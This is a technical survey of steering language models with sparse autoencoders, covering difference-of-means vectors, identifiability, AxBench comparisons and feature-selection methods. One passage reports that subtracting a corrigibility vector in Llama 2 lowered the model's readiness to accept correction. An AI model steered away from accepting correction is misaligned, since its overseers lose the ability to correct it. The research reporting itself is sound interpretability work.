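# Steering several concepts at once with sparse autoencoders, and the role of identifiability

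## Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and what identifiability means

Activation steering changes what a trained language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model computes its answer, the experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's intermediate results. It is difficult to find a vector that changes only one property of the text, such as its language or politeness. Sparse autoencoders can find many candidate vectors at once. Identifiability concerns whether each of these vectors corresponds to a single property or to a mixture of several.

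A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, called its activation or embedding, which contains 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Later layers can access the text only through these vectors, so a change made halfway up the stack carries through to the output.

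Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of another prompt at that layer. With the vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of its usual insult. In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

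One pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs. Each of their pairs contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. Write h(x) for the activation of text x at the chosen layer and token. The steering vector is then

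v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

and steering replaces h by h + αv, where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The name for this recipe is the difference of means, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages. For the same reason the texts need not come in pairs at all: *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies the formula to two separate sets of prompts, one that shows the concept and one that does not.

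The results vary by behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly a readiness to accept correction and modification, raised the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, should have raised the score on the same test but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60.

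Subtraction cancels whatever the two sides of a pair share and keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format or task framing, and the mean difference then includes these along with the intended concept. Even in the tightly matched pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, one side ends in "A" and the other in "B", and the activations separate by letter as well as by behaviour. Averaging removes the effect of the letter only if the behaviour is paired with "A" about as often as with "B".

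### The linear representation hypothesis

A vector taken from one set of prompts often works on prompts that had no part in making it. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use, behind every text there is an unobserved vector c with one coordinate for each concept (language, gender, tense and so on), and the model's activation z is a linear function of it:

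z = Ac.

The matrix A has one column per concept. Call column k aₖ, and write eₖ for the vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. If two texts differ only in concept k, and by an amount λ, then their activations differ by

A(c + λeₖ) − Ac = λaₖ.

The starting point c cancels, so moving concept k by λ adds the same vector whatever the text is about. This is why one steering vector can work for every prompt. Contrastive pairs that differ in one concept recover aₖ up to its length, and averaging over pairs only reduces noise. If the pairs differ in two concepts, the subtraction returns λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ instead, and if the two changes always occur in the same proportion, adding more pairs cannot separate them.

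Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model does not rule out linear representations of other concepts or in other models. The results also depend heavily on which concept researchers test. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activation's entries, identified the colour of each piece with only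 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead identified whether a piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the circle is still compatible with linearity, because it lies in a plane and two coordinates describe it linearly. But a single steering vector is no longer enough, since no one direction moves Monday to Tuesday and also Thursday to Friday. They also argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A direction added to an activation and a set of weights that reads a concept off it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length, so a successful probe does not guarantee a successful steering vector. Lee and colleagues note that the existing theory in favour of linearity covers only the last layer, which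 is why Joshi and colleagues take their activations mainly from there. Most steering experiments intervene in the middle of the network, where z = Ac is an assumption with some empirical support but no proof.

### The plain sparse autoencoder

Contrastive pairs presuppose that somebody has already named the concept and can write texts that differ in it and in little else. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large store of activations. It is a small network, separate from the language model, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Following the general form in Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, with the symbols adapted to those above, the encoder and the decoder are

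s = ReLU(E(z − b)),

ẑ = Ws + b′.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation z, multiplies the result by a learned matrix E, and applies ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. The resulting vector s is the code, and each of its entries is a feature. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary W and adds a second offset b′ to obtain ẑ, the reconstruction of z. Column k of W is the decoder direction of feature k, and steering with that feature means adding this column to the activation. The code typically has many more entries than the activation, but only a few are nonzero for any one input.

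Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + γ‖s‖₁

averaged over the data. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, familiar from classical sparse coding, is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, and the constant γ sets how strongly training favours codes with few and small entries. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries. With the penalty in place the lengths of the dictionary's columns need watching: if training could double every column and halve every code, the reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would fall by half. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, implementations often normalise the columns, which closes this loophole.

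ReLU matters for steering because it prevents negative entries in the code. A feature can therefore add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it, so a concept with two poles may take up two features. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and another nearly opposite to it.

The hope is that each column of W will match one column of A. But the loss measures only reconstruction error and the size of the codes, and a dictionary whose columns mix several concepts might do as well on both.

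### Identifiability and the rotated dictionary

A method is identifiable if, with enough data, every best-fitting solution equals the true one up to harmless changes. The definition therefore depends on which changes count as harmless. For the definitions, we assume that the dictionary has as many columns as there are concepts to recover and that the columns of A are linearly independent.

Linear identifiability means that the learned dictionary satisfies W = AL for some unknown invertible matrix L. The method has then found the right space, but each learned column is a weighted sum of true ones:

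wₖ = Σⱼ Lⱼₖ aⱼ.

Adding wₖ to an activation changes each concept j by Lⱼₖ. Permutation-and-scaling identifiability is much stricter and requires W = ADP, where the diagonal matrix D stretches, shrinks or flips each column and the permutation matrix P reorders them. Each learned column is then a multiple of one true column, so adding it changes only one concept.

Two dimensions are enough to see the difference. Let the first concept be language and the second gender, with true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that an activation of (3, 1) means language 3 and gender 1. Now turn the dictionary by 45 degrees. Its columns become r₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and r₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The code of the point (3, 1) in this dictionary is (2.83, −1.41), and indeed

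2.83 r₁ − 1.41 r₂ = (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

The reconstruction is exact, as it is for every other point in the plane. (This example allows negative codes. A ReLU autoencoder would need four columns, each direction and its opposite, but the same argument would apply.) Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to choose between the true dictionary and the rotated one. But steering with the rotated dictionary mixes the two concepts. Raising its first feature by 1 adds (0.71, 0.71), which moves language and gender together. Raising its second feature moves gender up and language down. Someone who knew the angle could still change language alone by adding 0.71 r₁ − 0.71 r₂, but the angle can't be determined from these data. As Joshi and colleagues observe, finding L requires pairs that differ in a single known concept, for each concept in turn. An unsupervised method was supposed to make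 such labelled examples unnecessary.

A sparsity penalty can distinguish the true dictionary from the rotated one. The point (1, 0), in which only language is present, has one non-zero entry in its true code and a penalty of 1. Its rotated code, (0.71, −0.71), has two non-zero entries and a penalty of 1.41. For a general point (a, b), the true penalty is |a| + |b| and the rotated penalty is √2 times the larger of |a| and |b|. The true dictionary therefore has the lower penalty whenever the weaker concept has less than about 41% of the strength of the stronger. When the two concepts have similar strength, the rotated dictionary has the lower penalty. For example, (1, 1) has a penalty of 2 in the true dictionary but only 1.41 in the rotated one, where a single feature represents the whole point.

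Yao and colleagues state in general terms that any invertible mixing of the dictionary's columns leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the code is adjusted to undo it, and that a penalty on the code's individual entries reduces this freedom to reordering and sign changes. But the true dictionary does not necessarily have the lowest penalty. Whether it does depends on how the concepts occur in the data, and the theory of recovery for sparse autoencoders consists largely of conditions on how they occur.

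The same literature uses "identifiable" in two other senses. One, from Nelson and colleagues, is agreement between training runs, meaning that two autoencoders trained independently on unlimited data should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Researchers can test this without knowing the true concepts, but it is a weaker condition than recovering them. If language and gender always occurred with equal strength, every run might settle on (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of the two, and the runs would agree perfectly. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary for recovering the true concepts, but not sufficient.

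Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that a model's outputs do not determine the steering vector. Let the matrix J describe how small changes in the activation alter the scores of the possible next tokens. Adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to a steering vector leaves those scores unchanged, at least to a first approximation. In their experiments on two models and five traits, adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector had a negligible average effect on the measured trait. This supports the conclusion only modestly, since a random direction among thousands would probably have little effect anyway. The result is also compatible with identifiability as defined above, because activations may determine the true direction of a concept even though other vectors would lead the model to write the same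 text.

### Two meanings of "multi-concept"

Joshi and colleagues use "multi-concept" to describe training data. They define a multi-concept shift as the difference between two texts that differ in several concepts, with no record of which ones. One of their examples pairs a description of a pretty, pink, matte frame with a description of an ugly, grey, metallic one. Both objects are round frames, so three of the five concepts differ. Such pairs are easy to collect because nobody has to hold all but one concept fixed. Their sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between the activations of paired texts and is designed to extract vectors that each change a single concept.

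In the other meaning, the experimenter intervenes to change several concepts in the same output, for example by adding α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ to the activation. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this would be useful for a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Such a model would assign a low probability to eloquent mathematics, and perhaps no prompt would elicit it, but steering might bring out both qualities together. If z = Ac held exactly and the two vectors were pure, adding the sum would change only those two concepts, by the chosen amounts. With the rotated dictionary, the experimenter could not control either concept separately.

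The two meanings are independent. A method can learn from pairs that differ in many concepts and then steer one concept at a time, as the sparse shift paper proves and tests. An experimenter can also build two vectors, each from pairs that differ in only one concept, and add both at once.

### What remains open when identifiability holds

Even permutation-and-scaling identifiability doesn't determine which concept each direction represents. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so nothing in the mathematics links a particular column to gender, for example. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each column in turn, letting the model generate text and seeing what has changed, which is slow for a dictionary with a thousand columns or more. In their own experiment on biographies, they instead chose the column that correlated most strongly with the dataset's gender labels. So labels may still be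 needed to name a direction, even though the method finds it without them.

The sign of each column is also undetermined. If the entry of D for the "English to French" column is negative, adding that column turns French into English. One trial is enough to find the sign, but the scale takes more work. The length of a learned column does not show how far adding it moves the concept, and normalising the columns removes any information the length might have held. Experimenters have to find the strength by trial, as they do for difference-of-means vectors. Turner and colleagues tuned their coefficient, and Panickssery and colleagues restricted theirs to a narrow range after finding that larger values made the text worse. A strength that suits one column may be far too weak or too strong for another, so anyone who wants to move two concepts by comparable amounts has to calibrate each separately.

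## Steering with one feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder

Most people who steer with a sparse autoencoder use one that someone else trained. GemmaScope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 features for a single layer, and similar collections exist for the Llama and Qwen models. The experimenter has to find a feature whose decoder direction produces the intended change, and then add that direction in the right amount.

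The simplest way to choose a feature is to search the feature descriptions for the concept. For each GemmaScope feature, the website Neuronpedia shows the texts that activate it most and a short description generated from such texts. An experimenter with labelled examples can instead pick the feature whose activation best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Both methods rely on when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Steering uses only the decoder column, and its effect depends on how later layers process it. A more direct method is therefore to add each candidate feature's decoder column and see how the output changes.

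Having chosen feature k, the experimenter can add its decoder direction wₖ to the activation, which gives z + αwₖ. The alternative is to clamp the feature: encode the activation, set entry k of the code to a fixed value v, and decode again. Because the decoder is linear, clamping shifts the reconstruction by

(v − sₖ)wₖ.

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while clamping moves activations furthest where the feature was weakest and not at all where it already had the value v. Clamping also replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce unless the experimenter adds that error back.

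The strength α again needs trial and error. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, multiplied the feature's largest recorded activation by a factor, tried 14 factors for each concept and kept the best. Strengths do not carry over between models, whose activations can differ greatly in length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average activation length of about 1,577 at the steered layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The last step is to check whether the steered text shows the concept, reads fluently and still answers the prompt. These aims conflict, and for every steering method Wu and colleagues tested, a larger factor made the responses follow the instruction less well.

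### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built the benchmark AxBench to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts. They used instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of the four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the GemmaScope labels, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represents it. For the methods that learn from examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 texts per concept, half of them containing the concept. They tested steering on ten general instructions per concept, using five to choose the steering factor and the other five to compute the score.

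A language model acting as judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer without the concept scores 0, and so does a text that repeats the concept's name and ignores the instruction. Two 2s and a 1 give 1.5.

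In a separate test, the same methods had to detect the concept in a text. The measure there is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept receives a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
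| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept and placed it before the instruction. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction per concept both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example responses. Prompting beat the sparse autoencoder on 94.5% of concepts, and the difference of means beat it on 58.7%, counting ties as half a win.

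The "simple baselines" in the benchmark's conclusion are therefore prompting and the difference of means. Several other simple methods, including the linear probe, steered worse than the sparse autoencoder. The difference of means performed much closer to the sparse autoencoder than to prompting, so most of prompting's advantage over the sparse autoencoder is an advantage over steering vectors in general.

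The last two rows of the table compare two ways of choosing a feature from the same dictionaries. Choosing by labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but hardly steered at all, which supports Yao and colleagues' warning about probes. If poor selection explains the low steering scores, better selection by activation will not fix them. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract properties.

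### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used many features that were never suitable for steering. Their selection rule starts from the decoder direction. They pass it through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, as if it were a final activation, and record the 20 tokens that it favours most. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and compute

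(1 − r/|V|) p,

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the value without steering. For a token near the top of the ranking the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the model now gives to one of the feature's own tokens.

Two features of Gemma-2 show the difference. One in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strength did not produce its concept, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". Another in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, high input scores occurred mostly in the first half of the network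 and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced words that accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Arad and colleagues first measured success as the number of favoured tokens in a short generated text. Dropping features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while dropping equally many at random had no significant effect. But the same token list defines both the selection rule and the measure of success. Their second test, on AxBench, is more informative because its judge scores the text against a description of the concept. They kept the benchmark's pairs of concept and feature for Gemma-2-9B and dropped pairs whose feature had an output score below a threshold:

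| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, score published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published score | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The improvement of two to three times that Arad and colleagues report compares the filtered features with the published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31, where the rerun alone accounts for three quarters of the rise. They suggest that the rerun came out higher because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Either could have changed the competitors' scores too, but they took those from the earlier publication. At layer 31 the filtered features overtook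 ReFT-r1, yet even the unfiltered ones had come within 0.014 of it. At layer 20 they reached 87% of its score. (The 90.7% given in the paper matches the score of LoRA, a fine-tuning method.)

The filter also removes concepts from the average when their features fail the threshold, while the averages for the other methods still include them. Arad and colleagues show that a test that takes little compute can predict which features will steer, and that choosing an input feature such as "primary" is an avoidable mistake. But they did not look for better features for the removed concepts, so they leave open whether the dictionary contains a working feature for every concept, and no selection rule can supply one that is missing.

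### Labels that hold at only one strength

A feature may affect the output and still have a misleading label. Researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen vary the strength and also compare the single feature with a group of features and with random directions. They call the resulting table of conditions a steering grid.

One feature of Qwen3-1.7B is most active where the model denies having thoughts or feelings, so it was labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Adding more of this feature reduced disclaimers, although the label implies that it should increase them. On eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers each, 87.5% of the unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. The share fell to 34.4% at a strength of +500 and to zero at +1000. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only 12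 of those 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, so the change of voice is hard to separate from a general breakdown of the text.

A similarly labelled feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. The share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100% (all 36 answers), which the label gave no reason to expect. Almost 89% of the steered answers were free of heavy repetition. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent change of this kind, mainly because Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed, so it is unknown how often labels fail in this way.

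The same experiments show that automatic fluency checks can miss repetition. One common check flags very short texts and immediate repetitions of a word or character. It flagged nothing for the Qwen feature at +500, even though the model was repeating whole phrases and the variety of words had fallen to less than half its normal level. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, can also miss the problem because repetitive text is easy to predict. Arad and colleagues used perplexity to choose the steering strength in their own token-counting test. The AxBench judge reads the response, so it is probably less prone to this error.

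### One concept, several features

Sparse autoencoders often split a broad concept into several similar features, so even the best single feature captures only part of it. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that steer with a hundred features or more. These methods rank features by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, keep the top k, and add up their decoder directions, weighted by average activation. Steering success did not keep rising as k increased. They also made 32 variants of a top-100 set by replacing half of its features with random ones ranked slightly lower, and some variants did better than the original. With 32 variants, some would probably do better by luck, so this is weak evidence that a better set can be found in advance.

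To remedy this, Liu and colleagues work down the ranking and, for each feature they accept, also include its nearest neighbours, the features with the most similar decoder directions in a wider pool of candidates. Neighbours get less weight the less they resemble the accepted feature. Liu and colleagues added this step to four existing selection methods and tested them on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B in resolving knowledge conflicts, changing sentiment and reducing toxicity. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, but many of the gains were small. Splitting therefore seems to be a real but limited source of failure in these tasks.

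Removing a concept through one feature can also fail because other features compensate for the loss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three nearly perpendicular Qwen features connected with introspection and subtracted each at a strength of 500. Unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup, remained intact. When they subtracted all three together, 7 of 72 texts contained meaningless placeholder codes in place of content. The larger total change cannot fully explain this, since random directions that distorted the activations about as much produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 texts. Five other groups of three features produced none in 360 texts, although they damaged the output in other ways. Seven texts are not many, and one of the three features subtracted alone at double strength also produced placeholder codes in 1 of 90 texts. Still, testing one feature at a time would have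 missed most of this effect.

A concept may also be spread over several layers. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next layer used if both are active on the same input and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It keeps the 30 links that occur most disproportionately in examples of the target behaviour. In each layer, it averages the decoder directions of the linked features and adds the result, using the same strength in every layer. The similarity threshold is meant to prevent the additions from working against each other.

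The tests covered eight cases, reducing toxicity (on two datasets), anger and sycophancy in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A setting counted as valid if it lowered the behaviour's score by at least 0.02 and kept perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. CircuitSteer was the only method with a valid setting in all eight cases, but it had the largest reduction in only three. The evidence that several layers are necessary is also mixed. On sycophancy in Gemma, the version restricted to one layer had no valid setting. In Llama, at the strength used for that comparison, the one-layer version reduced sycophancy by 0.193 and the full method by only 0.128, with more damage to fluency. On one of the toxicity datasets, the two versions tied in Llama, both at 0.12 times the normal perplexity. Perplexity that low may mean the text is repetitive, so the outputs themselves would need to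 be checked.

### Features without a constant effect

Even a well-chosen feature may do different things in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish value-like features, which are tied to a fixed piece of information such as a country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A feature that helps the model copy should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

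They tested this by removing features. Removing feature k changes the reconstruction by −sₖwₖ, which always points the same way. But the later layers process this change together with the rest of the prompt, so its effect on the scores of the possible next tokens can vary. Write Δᵢ for the change in these scores in context i. With n contexts, the average agreement is

C = (1 / n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ),

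where cos is the cosine of the angle between two changes. It is near 1 if removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction.

Hoang and colleagues used three kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They found the value-like features with prompts about which country a city is in, and the pointer-like ones with copying, rule-following and translation tasks. A single stable direction was very rare, occurring in 25 of 10,632 value-like features with enough data and in 3 of 239 pointer-like selections. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like features, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually a space of several dimensions. The pointer-like features clearly affected the model's performance. In one task, removing nine of them cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine comparable features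 left it at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying. This is plausible for these operations, and better selection would not help, because the required change depends on the prompt. The results are weaker evidence against steering in general than they appear. A direction can change one concept consistently without always favouring the same tokens. For example, a perfect vector for the French language would fail the same test, since it should make the French word for "bread" more likely in one sentence and the word for "cat" more likely in another. The value-like set also contained up to a fifth of a dictionary's features, many of which may have marginal effects. Finally, removing a feature at its natural strength differs from adding it at many times that strength.

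The output score of Arad and colleagues is higher for features that promote a fixed list of tokens. It therefore suits a concept such as "hair", but selecting features by it may exclude one for an abstract property that appears in different words each time.

### The dispute in late 2026

Saadatinia and colleagues still describe it as debated whether steering with sparse autoencoders beats simpler methods, and add that selecting features by causal influence largely closes the gap. This is fair for the gap to other steering vectors, subject to the reservations about the rerun. It does not hold for prompting, which scores about twice as high on AxBench as the filtered features. The gap between prompting and sparse autoencoders may also grow with model size. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for sparse autoencoders stayed near 0.165.

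Prompting does not always work best. In Saadatinia and colleagues' experiments, it had no valid setting in four of the eight cases, although it reduced sycophancy in Llama by 0.202, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer. Liu and colleagues did not test prompting, but they compared their methods with the difference of means. All four selection methods beat it in five of six combinations of model and task, even without the added neighbours. In the sixth, knowledge conflicts in Gemma, the difference of means beat all four, even with the neighbours.

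Both Liu and colleagues and Saadatinia and colleagues get these better results by choosing features with contrasting sets of examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. An experimenter who has such examples can compute the difference of means with almost no extra work, so a sparse autoencoder is worth using only if it steers better or with fewer side effects.

There is little evidence on side effects. CircuitSteer lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about three percentage points in both models. On harmless prompts it raised perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 or more for the difference of means at a single layer. These tests measure general competence and fluency, so they would not detect a vector that changes a second concept along with the intended one. The AxBench judge could give full marks to a fluent French answer produced with the rotated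 direction that moves language and gender together, even if the steering had also changed the gender of the person described. No selection rule can prevent this if every available decoder column mixes concepts.

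## When an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovers the true concepts, and when it does not

Whether a decoder column moves one concept or several depends on what the autoencoder learned in training. Training provides only activations, from which the autoencoder has to find both the dictionary A and the concept vector c behind each input. Many combinations of A and c usually fit the same activations. Researchers have proved that recovery succeeds under some conditions and fails under others, and they have measured how far real dictionaries are from the ideal.

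### More concepts than dimensions

If we know A, and its columns are linearly independent, we can easily solve z = Ac for c. But language models probably represent far more concepts than an activation has entries, which is called superposition. In that case, A has more columns than rows, so some non-zero vector u satisfies Au = 0. Adding any multiple of u to c leaves z unchanged, so infinitely many concept vectors produce the same activation.

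Three concept directions of length 1 that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero. The concept vectors (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) differ by 0.3 in every coordinate, so they produce the same activation, and no method can tell them apart. But if we know that at most two concepts are active at once, and never with negative strength, only (0.4, 0.2, 0) is possible.

Sparsity can make it possible to recover concepts even when they outnumber the dimensions of an activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) draws on compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of n concepts are active at once, an activation needs only on the order of K log(n/K) entries for recovery to be possible. With 16,896 concepts and 36 active at a time, this expression is about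 220, while an activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries. The comparison is rough because the bound leaves out a constant factor. The bound also assumes that A is known and that its columns are sufficiently distinct.

### Incoherence and restricted isometry

Incoherence is the simpler way of making "sufficiently distinct" precise. It requires the directions of any two concepts to be nearly perpendicular, so that

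|aᵢ · aⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖)

is small whenever i and j differ. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Restricted isometry is a condition on groups of columns. For some small δ, every vector c with at most K non-zero entries must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Ac‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖².

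A roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. When two codes each have K active concepts, their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries. If A also roughly preserves the length of these differences, two clearly different codes cannot produce nearly the same activation.

Now suppose the directions for French and Spanish have a cosine of 0.95, say a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.95, 0.31). The concept vectors of a purely French and a purely Spanish text, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart. Their activations are only 0.32 apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. A single column halfway between the two directions reconstructs either text with a squared error of 2.5%. Keeping a separate column for each language therefore reduces the error only slightly, and training may use the second column for something else.

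Even if the autoencoder keeps both, small errors have large effects on steering. The direction (1, 0.1) is within 6 degrees of French, but it equals 0.70a₁ + 0.32a₂, so adding it raises Spanish almost half as much as French.

Concepts can also be correlated in that they occur in the same texts. Incoherence does not rule this out, so any theory of recovery also needs conditions on c.

### True directions with wrong codes

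Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a model in which all concepts are independent and have the same distribution. Each is absent with probability S and otherwise has a positive strength. Their autoencoder uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no offsets:

s = ReLU(Wᵀz), ẑ = Ws.

The autoencoder minimises only reconstruction error, with no penalty on the code. The columns of A have length 1. Wherever concepts share dimensions, their directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, such as the triangle above. Earlier experiments with small networks found such arrangements.

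Cui and colleagues derive a closed-form solution. If the autoencoder has at least as many features as there are concepts, W = A minimises the loss, up to the order of the columns and some unused ones. Entry k of the code is then

sₖ = ReLU(cₖ + Σⱼ≠ₖ (aₖ · aⱼ) cⱼ).

The sum includes interference from other active concepts, which is zero or negative in these arrangements. In one of their examples, the first concept has its own dimension and the other two point in opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The concept vector (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) gives the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second concept's value falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the first concept now appears strongest. In the triangle, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) gives (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the three active concepts are missing from the code.

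Cui and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features. This matters less for steering, because if W = A, every decoder column is a true concept direction, and adding it changes one concept even though the codes are wrong. Clamping would be less accurate, because the amount it adds depends on the code. In the example with opposite directions, the concept vector (0.5, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation as the original vector, so no encoder could have recovered the original strengths.

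Recovery becomes exact when the concepts are extremely sparse. As the sparsity S approaches 1, almost every input with any active concept has only one. No other concept then interferes with it, and ReLU sets any negative entries for the inactive concepts to zero, so s = c. This requires only that no two directions have a positive cosine.

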